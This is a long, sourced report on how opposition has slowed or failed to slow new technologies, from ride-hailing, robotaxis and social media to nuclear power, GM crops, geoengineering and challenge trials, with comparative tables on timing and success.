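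Workers gained most in Europe. In 2021 the United Kingdom's Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a status between employee and contractor, and Uber began giving them a minimum wage, holiday pay and pensions. Britain remained one of Uber's largest markets. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

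The EU tried to settle platform workers' employment status across its member states with the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. As Simet and Bacciarelli explain, workers count as employees if the platform directs what they do, unless the company proves otherwise. The directive also requires companies to tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a human may suspend or dismiss someone. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, though many are genuinely self-employed.

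Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions warn some governments plan to weaken existing labor law in the process. The EU can take late governments to court and seek fines, but in most member states the directive's main protections will arrive at least 15 years after Uber first came to Europe.

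### The Cruise suspension

Companies had to get permission before they could run robotaxis, which are taxis without a human driver. California's legislature passed a law on self-driving cars in 2012, before anyone was selling rides in them. Under rules that took effect in 2018, a company needed one permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars without a driver and another to offer them to the public. To charge for rides, it also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

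San Francisco officials complained that robotaxis were blocking streets and obstructing emergency crews. Activists disabled some of the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission nevertheless let Waymo, a sister company of Google, and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Within days, after more incidents, including a collision with a fire truck, Cruise agreed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles to halve its fleet.

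On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), Cruise met with officials the day after the accident and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on October 13. On October 24 the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits.

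The 2012 law and the 2018 rules allowed the DMV to suspend a permit immediately, without first winning in court, if the cars were unsafe or the company had misrepresented their safety. The agency cited both grounds. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime, whereas Uber had kept its cars on London's streets through two appeals. Cruise had to show that it had fixed the problems before its cars could return, and police could impound any car it ran in defiance of the order.

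Opponents of robotaxis were only partly responsible for the suspension. They had lost at the CPUC two months earlier, and the suspension resulted more from a serious accident and missing footage than from their campaign. Without the accident or the missing footage, the DMV might have only cut the fleet again. But opponents' complaints had already put Cruise under scrutiny, and the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) called on the CPUC to reverse the expansion for the whole industry.

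Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the order and never regained its California permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension helped put Cruise out of business, but robotaxis continued to spread under Waymo, which kept its permits and grew from about 50,000 paid trips a week in May 2024 to more than half a million by November 2026.

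### Waymo and its opponents in 2026

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act over smaller problems. New rules in April 2026 let it limit a fleet's size, hours or roads instead, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Waymo soon faced the narrower kind of restriction. It had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and resumed them in July. On November 5 three of its cars entered another closed work zone, near Burlingame, and the next day one tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways starting November 11. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports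 that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every other market but kept running on ordinary streets. The restriction came six days after the Burlingame incident, faster than in the Cruise case, and it hurt the company much less.

Organized opponents have done better in places that Waymo hasn't entered. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo served 15 American cities in November 2026. New York, the country's largest taxi market, was not among them. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes its absence to the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions. In Massachusetts, the governor's office dropped a provision to legalize driverless ride services from an economic development bill after union leaders objected (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

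Both states would have to change their laws before Waymo could carry paying passengers without a driver, so opponents win as long as legislators do nothing. By contrast, Uber was already operating when taxi drivers fought it, so inaction by officials helped the company.

Ride-hailing has also produced some of the new opposition. The Massachusetts campaign included the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers and exists because voters gave them the right to organize in 2024. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that the rally took place in Cambridge in October 2026. In *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, Landymore (2026) reports that a drivers' union in Atlanta says robotaxis are lowering its members' pay. In California, the Teamsters filed a lawsuit in August. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing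 to stop it* (R Street Institute, 2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, describes the suit as an attempt to block the technology.

Uber has reasons both to support robotaxis and to oppose them. Its app has offered Waymo rides in Atlanta since 2025, but Uber matches passengers with drivers and could lose business if Waymo sells rides directly. In September 2026, *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Uber had sided with a union against driverless cars, with Waymo as the real target.

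## Social media, 2004 to the present

Social media companies needed even less permission than Uber. Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook for Harvard students in February 2004 and opened it to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006, and no agency had to approve either step. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, also protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. Opponents therefore had no equivalent of a reactor license to contest, and for more than a decade few politicians wanted to challenge the companies.

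### Why hostility took so long

In September 2006 Facebook introduced News Feed, which showed people what their friends were doing on the site, and hundreds of thousands of users joined Facebook groups to protest it. The company added privacy settings but kept the feed. A year later it launched Beacon, which told people what their friends had bought on other websites. Users petitioned against Beacon and sued, and Facebook shut it down in 2009.

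These campaigns sought to improve Facebook rather than shrink it. Politicians also had reasons to like the site. Barack Obama's presidential campaigns used it to find supporters, and many journalists credited it with helping protesters overthrow the governments of Tunisia and Egypt in 2011. However, in 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Facebook to get users' consent before sharing data more widely than their privacy settings allowed. That was arguably the first binding restriction, eight years after the launch, but it didn't prevent the leak that later made the company notorious.

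In 2014 a researcher named Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz app to collect Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. About 270,000 people installed the app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends, so Kogan obtained records on up to 87 million people.

In December 2015, The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica, then working for Senator Ted Cruz, was using data taken from Facebook users without their knowledge. The story soon faded. The firm went on to work for Donald Trump's winning campaign, and Facebook later admitted that Russian propaganda might have reached 126 million Americans. On March 17, 2018, The New York Times and The Observer published a fuller account from a former employee, and within a month Zuckerberg was testifying before Congress. By then many people were looking for an explanation of the 2016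 election, and the account seemed to offer one, although nobody has shown that the firm's methods changed the result.

Counting from 2004 overstates how long the public took to react to social media, because people could hardly have organized against Facebook's influence on national politics before it had any. Facebook had about a million users at the end of 2004 and did not reach a billion until October 2012, four years before Trump's election.

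### Opinion before and after

Journalists called the new hostility toward technology companies the "techlash". In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought these companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019, while the share with negative views rose from 17 to 33 percent. Gallup and Knight Foundation's *Techlash?* reports a similar drop in positive views of the internet industry, from 60 to 43 percent over the same years. Comparisons four years apart can't separate the effect of the 2016 election from that of the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

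Some of the decline may have had little to do with technology. The Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* points out that churches, colleges and the media had also lost favor, and that technology companies still ranked second among the institutions in Pew's poll.

Opinion fell by similar amounts in both parties between 2015 and 2019, but their complaints differed. Democrats tended to want platforms to remove more falsehoods and abuse, while many Republicans thought the platforms were already censoring them. Pew Research Center's *Republicans grow more critical of big corporations, banks, other institutions* (2021) reports that positive views among Republicans then fell from 58 to 38 percent in two years, while Democrats' views improved. (Pew's earlier survey had put Republicans at 44 percent in 2019, so the two series shouldn't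 be joined.) Disagreement over what was wrong with Facebook made it hard for a majority to write a law to fix it. Both parties did object to harm to children, and that complaint later produced most of the American restrictions.

### What users and advertisers did

After the Cambridge Analytica reports, the hashtag #DeleteFacebook spread widely. Brian Acton, who co-founded WhatsApp and became a billionaire by selling it to Facebook, endorsed it. In a Pew survey a few months later, 42 percent of American Facebook users said they had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year. Most seem to have returned, since 68 percent of American adults used Facebook in early 2018 and 69 percent did in 2019. The company's financial reports also show no sign of a mass departure.

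| Year | Facebook's monthly users at year's end (billions) | Company revenue ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.86 | 27.6 |
| 2017 | 2.13 | 40.7 |
| 2018 | 2.32 | 55.8 |
| 2019 | 2.50 | 70.7 |
| 2020 | 2.80 | 86.0 |
| 2021 | 2.91 | 117.9 |
| 2022 | 2.96 | 116.6 |

The same gap between opinion and use has since appeared with AI, but one cause is specific to social media. A social network is worth more to each user when more of their friends belong, which economists call a network effect. Suppose someone has 100 friends on a network, gets $1 of value a month from each, and would pay $30 a month to escape its data collection. If they left while all their friends stayed, they would lose $100 of value a month and gain $30. Leaving becomes worthwhile only after more than 70 of the friends have left, and those friends face the same problem.

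Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues ran an experiment with American college students, described in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). Students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people approve of a network, and a ban might be popular among the same people who ignored a boycott.

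An advertiser boycott also failed to hurt Facebook. In July 2020, more than 1,000 businesses, including Unilever and Starbucks, stopped advertising on the site in a civil rights campaign against hate speech. But Facebook had millions of advertisers, and the hundred biggest supplied only about 6 percent of its advertising revenue. If all hundred had stayed away for a month, the company would have lost about half a percent of its annual revenue. Its revenue that quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier. No small group of buyers had the power over Facebook that British supermarkets had over GM ingredients. The campaign did win some changes, including outside audits of how Facebook handled hate speech.

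Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, reported its first fall in annual revenue for 2022. Apple had begun requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them, and Meta estimated that this would cost it $10 billion that year. A weak advertising market and competition from TikTok also hurt its revenue. Apple controlled the software through which Meta reached iPhone users, and its permission screen let them refuse tracking while still using Meta's apps to keep in touch with friends.

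### The GDPR

The EU adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016, seven months before Trump's election, so it was not a reaction to Cambridge Analytica. The law, which began to apply on May 25, 2018, requires organizations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to limit that use to a stated purpose. Martin and von Grafenstein note in *Innovation and the GDPR* that few of the rules were wholly new, since the EU had regulated personal data since 1995. The fines were much larger than before, up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The GDPR was therefore closer to planned regulation than to backlash, though public anger over privacy contributed to it.

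Online tracking fell sharply at first. In one study reviewed by Martin and von Grafenstein, European visitors to news and media sites received about 87 cookies from outside companies just before the law applied and 32 just after. The number then rose to 58. Many sites had learned to design consent screens that nudged people to click "accept".

The best-known claim of damage from the GDPR concerns phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate at which new apps arrived fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so in their view the law had kept out valuable apps as well as junk.

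Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps at the time. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store saw no comparable drop. The decline in Google's store also began more than a month before the GDPR applied, with 116,654 apps disappearing in a single day. Google's purge could therefore account for most of the lost apps, which is a serious problem for the estimate. But Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one, so the law had some effect, even if it was much smaller than estimated.

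Researchers also dispute the GDPR's effect on business computing. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from a global cloud provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than the trend among the American firms implied. These gaps reflect slower growth, not absolute declines. Martin and von Grafenstein note that European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, and suggest that America's AI boom may explain why use grew even faster there. Demirer and colleagues themselves estimate that the law raised firms' production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small share of those costs.

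*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American venture capitalists made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018, especially with newer and data-related companies. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, estimates that their investment there fell by 13 percent.

Martin and von Grafenstein had expected the GDPR to have little effect, but concluded that on balance it had significantly hurt European innovation. Their evidence suggests that it slowed the large platforms less. People readily let companies they already use collect their data, but few agree to share it with outsiders. A startup without customers of its own needs outside data more than Facebook does, and it has fewer lawyers. The GDPR therefore probably made it harder to compete with the biggest companies, which many of its supporters had hoped it would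 restrain.

### Haugen and the state laws

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal research copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. According to one company slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that many teenagers found Instagram helpful. Within weeks it paused work on a version of Instagram for children under 13. The documents didn't settle whether Instagram caused harm, but they showed that Facebook had studied the possibility and kept the results private, which later helped people suing the company.

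Congress held hearings but passed no general law on children's use of social media in the next three years. In March 2023, 19 years after Facebook's launch, Utah became the first state to require parents' consent for minors' accounts. NetChoice, a trade association backed by Meta and Google, sued over many of the laws that followed, and federal judges blocked those of Arkansas, Ohio and Utah on free speech grounds. But in August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the case continued, although one justice wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. A month later an appeals court upheld most of California's limits on "addictive" feeds for minors.

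Legislators kept passing laws on children and social media. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids* (2026) reports that at least 20 states did so in 2025, a count that includes rules on phones in schools.

### Phones in schools and Australia's ban

School phone bans spread more easily because teachers could enforce them and technology companies had little standing to object. France banned phones in primary and lower secondary schools in 2018, and by the end of 2024 UNESCO, the UN's education agency, counted 79 education systems with some kind of ban. The benefits seem modest. A comparison of 30 English secondary schools, published in 2025, found that pupils at schools with strict rules used their phones less during the school day but not overall, and their well-being was no better. Research in Florida found that suspensions rose in the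 first year of a ban and test scores rose slightly in the second.

Australia went much further. In November 2024, its parliament voted to bar people under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The law took effect on December 10, 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook's launch. Companies that fail to take reasonable steps to keep children out risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalties.

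By January 2026, platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts under Australia's teen social media ban. But three months into the ban, more than eight in ten teenagers were still active on social media, according to a survey of more than 4,000 people by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator (The News International, *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban*, 2026). A British study found that the share was 85 percent among those aged 12 to 15 (South China Morning Post, *Australia PM*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese conceded that the ban was too easy to avoid, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* that the government wanted tougher enforcement.

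Age checks were the weak point. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a commercial survey in which only 31 percent of children had ever had a face scan to estimate their age, and nearly half of those scanned had passed as older than 16. Barring an account is a much weaker control than refusing a building permit, because a child can open another account in minutes.

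Despite these figures, the ban may still have had some effect. The law allows children to watch some videos without an account, so not everyone still using social media is evading the ban. Before the ban, an eSafety survey found that 96 percent of children aged 10 to 15 had used social media. The fall to 85 percent suggests that perhaps one teenager in ten stopped, though the surveys are only roughly comparable because their questions and age groups differed. The commercial survey found other children switching to services such as Discord and YouTube Kids. They don't seem to have turned to AI chatbots instead, since Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in their chatbot use.

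Other governments didn't wait for these results. France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 to ban social media for children under 15, and in February Spain's prime minister announced plans to ban it for those under 16. In March Indonesia's government ordered platforms it considered high-risk to begin removing users under 16.

### The addictive-design trials

American plaintiffs got around Section 230 by suing over how companies had built their apps instead of what users had posted. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley argued that features such as autoplay had hooked her as a child and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before trial. On March 25, 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes this as the first time a jury had treated social media apps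 as defective products.

Kaley won $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owes 70 percent of the total, or $4.2 million. The judge refused to order a new trial, and Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The sum is trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar suits are pending. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount, the companies would owe $18 billion.

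In August, four states began a federal trial in Oakland, the first of 29 states to try consumer protection claims against Meta (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to hook children and had hidden the risks to their mental health. Meta settled during the trial, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. The judge soon approved the deal. The payment equals at most about a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue.

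New Mexico pursued its own cases. A jury there ordered Meta to pay $375 million over child safety the day before the Los Angeles verdict, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026). In September another jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times, including about its investigation of outside app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In October a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. If that judgment survives, the largest penalty connected with Cambridge Analytica will have come more than eight years after the scandal. The FTC's $5 billion fine in 2019, then a record for a privacy case, didn't visibly slow the company's growth.

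### Does social media harm teenagers?

Scientists still disagree about the harm that these laws and lawsuits are meant to address. The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt argue that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. In US government surveys, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2011 to 29 percent in 2021. Many other things could have contributed to this rise, including the pandemic and changes in how readily teenagers report distress, so the trend alone is weak evidence for their argument.

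A study of Facebook's first years offers better evidence of cause and effect. The site reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared student health surveys from before and after it arrived. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), they found that mental health worsened at colleges with access. The decline was about a fifth as large as the one that typically follows losing a job. But the students were older than the teenagers in today's debate, and early Facebook had no endless stream of recommended videos.

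The best-known evidence on the other side is *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), in which Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Haidt and Twenge objected that the study grouped social media with television and games, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. A small average association could also hide serious harm to a minority. But even a stronger correlation wouldn't show that social media makes teenagers unhappy, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

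On this evidence, social media probably harms some teenagers, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the rise in depression. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that research didn't support the claim that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population. Australia's parliament passed its ban eleven months later. The Los Angeles jury had an easier question, because it only had to decide whether the apps had been a substantial factor in harming one woman.

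In most experiments, participants were asked to quit social media while their friends stayed on it. This may make them feel excluded, so the results may understate the benefit of everyone quitting together. Australia's ban could test that, but only if enough teenagers stop using social media.

### What slowed

The backlash reduced some uses of social media, and perhaps the number of young users in Australia, but it didn't stop companies from improving their products. TikTok passed a billion monthly users in September 2021, in the middle of the techlash, by recommending videos from strangers more effectively than its rivals. Facebook and Instagram then rebuilt their feeds similarly. Meta's annual spending on research and development rose from about $10 billion in 2018 to $44 billion in 2024, though much of that went to virtual reality and AI.

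Opponents had more success against products that were new or still being planned. Instagram for children was one example. Another was Facebook's system for recognizing faces in photographs, which the company shut down in 2021 after paying $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law. Its biggest retreat was Libra, a digital currency it announced in June 2019. Politicians and central bankers attacked the plan within days, many citing the company's record on privacy, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal withdrew that October. The project sold its assets in early 2022 without issuing a coin. Unlike News Feed, a currency needed the cooperation of banks and regulators before Facebook could launch it.

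## How long resistance took and how often it worked

The time it took for people to resist a new technology has varied widely. Taxi drivers objected to Uber within two months, while farm laborers took more than four decades to rise against the threshing machine. In the table below, the figures in parentheses are months since the technology's first commercial use anywhere. For nuclear power, they are months since the first American plant, because the other dates in that row are also American.

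Opposition begins with the first recorded collective action, such as a protest or a lawsuit. The orders that Uber ignored in 2010 don't count as binding restrictions. Slowing means the first clear drop in the technology's growth or in a count such as orders or approvals, whatever the cause. The months are approximate where only the year is known.

| Technology | First commercial use | Organized opposition | Binding restriction | Measurable slowing | Reversal |
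|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines, England | 1786 (invention) | August 1830 (529) | Winter of 1830–31, farmers set machines aside (about 535) | Reported but never measured | Complete by the 1880s (about 1,200) |
| Nuclear power, United States | 1957 | 1956 (−12) | July 1971, Calvert Cliffs ruling (168) | 1975, orders collapse (216) | 2023, first new Vogtle reactor opens (792) |
| GM crops, Europe | May 1994 | November 1996 (30) | February 1997, Austrian ban (33) | April 1998, last crop approvals (47) | May 2004, imports only (120) |
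| Ride-hailing | July 2010 | September 2010 (2) | July 2015, UberPop in France (60) | 2019, New York only (108) | None in France or New York |
| Robotaxis, California | October 2020, in Phoenix | Mid-2023 (33) | October 2023, Cruise suspension (36) | October 2023, Cruise only (36) | None for Cruise |
| Social media | February 2004 | September 2006 (31) | 2012, FTC privacy order (101) | None overall | None needed |

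Counting earlier restrictions in other countries would shorten some of these delays. The Luddites are not included because the knitting frame was already an old machine in 1811 and their main quarrel was over wages. Griffin points out in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that workers often broke machines to put pressure on an employer. Miners on strike near Newcastle in 1789 even smashed the pumping engines that made deep mining possible.

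Excluding threshing machines, the first binding restriction took between 33 months and 14 years to arrive. The later cases don't fit Bauer's view that controversy was arriving sooner with each new technology. Facebook launched ten years after GM crops but went about three times as long without a restriction.

### Other ways to start the clock

A different starting date can change these delays several-fold. Austria banned GM maize 33 months after the Flavr Savr tomato went on sale in the United States, but only 12 months after British supermarkets began selling GM food. California suspended Cruise 36 months after Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, but about two months after letting Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. If the count for Facebook starts in October 2012, when it reached a billion users, the delay before Utah's law on minors' accounts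 falls from 229 months to 125.

The delay depends just as much on what counts as resistance. When a farmer in Wimbledon installed a threshing machine in 1791 and offered to thresh his neighbors' grain, local laborers threatened revenge and arson. Griffin calls this the first recorded threat against a threshing machine. If such threats count as organized opposition, the delay before resistance falls from 44 years to five. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates American resistance to nuclear power from 1964, when the Bodega Bay plant was abandoned. By that standard, the first restriction took seven years rather than 14.

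It might be fairer to measure reaction time from when a technology became common enough to harm people who hadn't chosen it. But that date isn't recorded, so a historian who knows when the protests began can pick one that makes the reaction look fast or slow. The evidence supports the rough claim that restrictions usually took years, but not a forecast in months.

### What made a brake strong

Five conditions plausibly make resistance more effective, though no case meets all five: the technology has a few fixed control points, its harm is local and visible, customers barely feel its benefits, an easy substitute exists, and the state has little interest in it.

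| Case | Control points open to opponents | Visible local harm | Customers felt the benefit | Easy substitute | Strong state backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines, England | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spread more slowly |
| Nuclear power, United States | Several | Yes | Barely | Yes | At first | Orders ended |
| Nuclear power, France | Few | Yes | Barely | No | Yes | Built largely as planned |
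| GM crops, Europe | Approvals, supermarkets | Not shown | No | Yes | No | Hardly planted |
| GM crops, United States | Few | Not shown | Farmers only | Yes | Yes | Spread quickly |
| Ride-hailing | Few at first | Yes | Yes | Often poor | Divided | Kept growing |
| Cruise robotaxis | State permits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Divided | Shut down |
| Social media | Almost none | Hard to trace | Yes | Poor | Some | Kept growing |

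Whether resistance worked depended most on whether the technology needed a permit. American nuclear reactors and Cruise's driverless cars did, while Uber and Facebook launched without one. There are exceptions in both directions. Threshing machines needed no permit, but they still spread more slowly after 1830, probably because farmers feared arson. French reactors did need permits, but opponents could rarely contest them.

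Swiss activists proposed letting local authorities decide on reactor sites, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. Voters kept that power with the central government by a margin of about 1 percent, and the nuclear program continued.

Visible harm is a poor predictor of whether resistance succeeds. Resistance to GM food was strongest in Europe, though it had no proven victims there. Uber kept growing in cities where taxi drivers had visibly lost income. Visible harm helps people organize, but it doesn't give them a way to block the technology.

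Uber and Facebook also had users who valued the service, whereas nuclear electricity is no different to the customer from any other kind. American shoppers noticed no benefit from GM soy either, but the seed companies' customers were farmers, who saved labor by growing it. English farmers had also saved labor with threshing machines, but many still set them aside.

A restriction is easier to accept when there is a substitute. European supermarkets could buy non-GM soy from Brazil, and American utilities could burn coal. Substitutes also made it easier to accept limits on CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Environmental groups helped to win the first American bans in the late 1970s, after scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. By the mid-1980s DuPont, a major producer, expected to profit from selling replacements, and it supported an international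 treaty to limit CFCs. But a substitute alone doesn't give anyone a reason to switch, since American food companies could have bought non-GM soy too.

State interest helped protect French reactors and English knitting frames, but it did not protect the Soviet nuclear weapons program in Kazakhstan, where a protest movement forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests scheduled for 1989. Few technologies mattered more to the Soviet state, but it was then losing control of the country. A government's ability to enforce its decisions may therefore matter more than its interest in a technology.

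Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows the outcomes. A narrower rule fits most of them better: opponents need to be able to put pressure on someone who can block the technology and would lose little by doing so. British supermarkets in 1999 and California's motor vehicle department in 2023 both fit that description. French ministers could have stopped the reactors but had strong reasons to build them.

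### The fights that people forget

The best-known cases are a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember resistance that worked. Suppose opponents fought 100 technologies and slowed 10 of them. If historians remember nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures, they will know of 9 successes and 9 failures. Resistance will seem to have worked half the time, although it actually worked 10 percent of the time.

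Many failed attempts to stop a new technology are little known. Griffin mentions that rioters in 1816 attacked mole plows, which cut drains under fields, and that laborers who were used to the sickle broke scythes after the Swing riots. Farmers went on using both tools. Printing presses, power looms, ride-hailing and social media also spread despite protests. Other failures are missing from this list because newspapers and officials seldom recorded grumbling or threats that had no effect. In 1675 London weavers spent four days breaking and burning looms that let one man do the work of nearly twenty, but nobody knows how long the looms had been in use or how people had objected before then.

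The bias can also run the other way, because a technology that opponents stop early may look in hindsight as if it was never practical. In 1971 the US Senate cut off funding for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, after the government had provided more than $1 billion. Over 30 environmental, labor and consumer groups had lobbied against it, but its technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more. Measuring delays from first commercial use worsens this bias because it excludes technologies that opponents stopped before anyone could sell them, such as Facebook's digital currency.

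AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint can happen, but not how often, because the project includes a technology only if somebody held back. Calculating a success rate would require a list of technologies chosen regardless of what happened to them, such as every major product launched in a given decade.

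The project has investigated three cases. Nuclear power is one, and the others are geoengineering and human challenge trials.

### Geoengineering experiments

One form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates its direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and its global benefit at roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Researchers had planned two outdoor experiments since 2010, and neither took place.

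In 2021 a Harvard team wanted to test its equipment on a balloon in northern Sweden without releasing any particles. Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, published a letter against the test, and an advisory committee at Harvard put it on hold about a month later. The timing suggests the letter was the main reason. Campaigners also opposed SPICE, a British experiment canceled in 2012, but its lead scientist blamed the cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent application.

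Scientists' own reluctance had done more than public anger to hold back geoengineering research. According to AI Impacts, they published only one or two papers a year on the subject before 2006, when the prominent scientist Paul Crutzen broke a taboo on it, and more than 50 a year by 2009. Korzekwa suggests that scientists' disapproval may reach further than public opinion, because a research community crosses borders, while public attitudes to something like nuclear power differ between countries.

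The trillions in forgone benefits also make the resistance look stronger than it was. Those benefits would be spread across the world, so no company or country could collect most of them. Korzekwa thinks this is the biggest reason to doubt that the project's cases show strong resistance to temptation.

### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. According to Korzekwa, such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but the first challenge trial for a COVID vaccine began only after regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process.

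*Study Results Show Public Support for Alternative Vaccine Design* reports that a survey in several countries found broad support for faster trial designs, so public opposition was not the obstacle in 2020. Ethics boards made the decision. A 1974 law had established these boards in the United States after scandals over medical research, and like nuclear regulators, they get more blame for harm than credit for benefits. An old backlash can thus leave behind institutions that keep blocking things after the public has stopped objecting.

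The trials are also more common than the project implies. AI Impacts says regulation has reduced them almost to nothing, and Korzekwa cites a count of at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018. But PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports that about 30 now begin each year, or 2 percent of all infectious disease trials, and that the number is rising. The older count was a minimum, so it may have missed many.

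### Harrison's estimates

Even where a restriction followed a protest, the protest may have contributed little. Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in protests against AI, tried to put numbers on the contribution. Each estimate is the probability of the outcome with the protests minus its probability without them:

| Outcome | Contribution of protests (percentage points) |
|---|---|
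| Britain's stricter emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of the Harvard balloon test | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's shift toward a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
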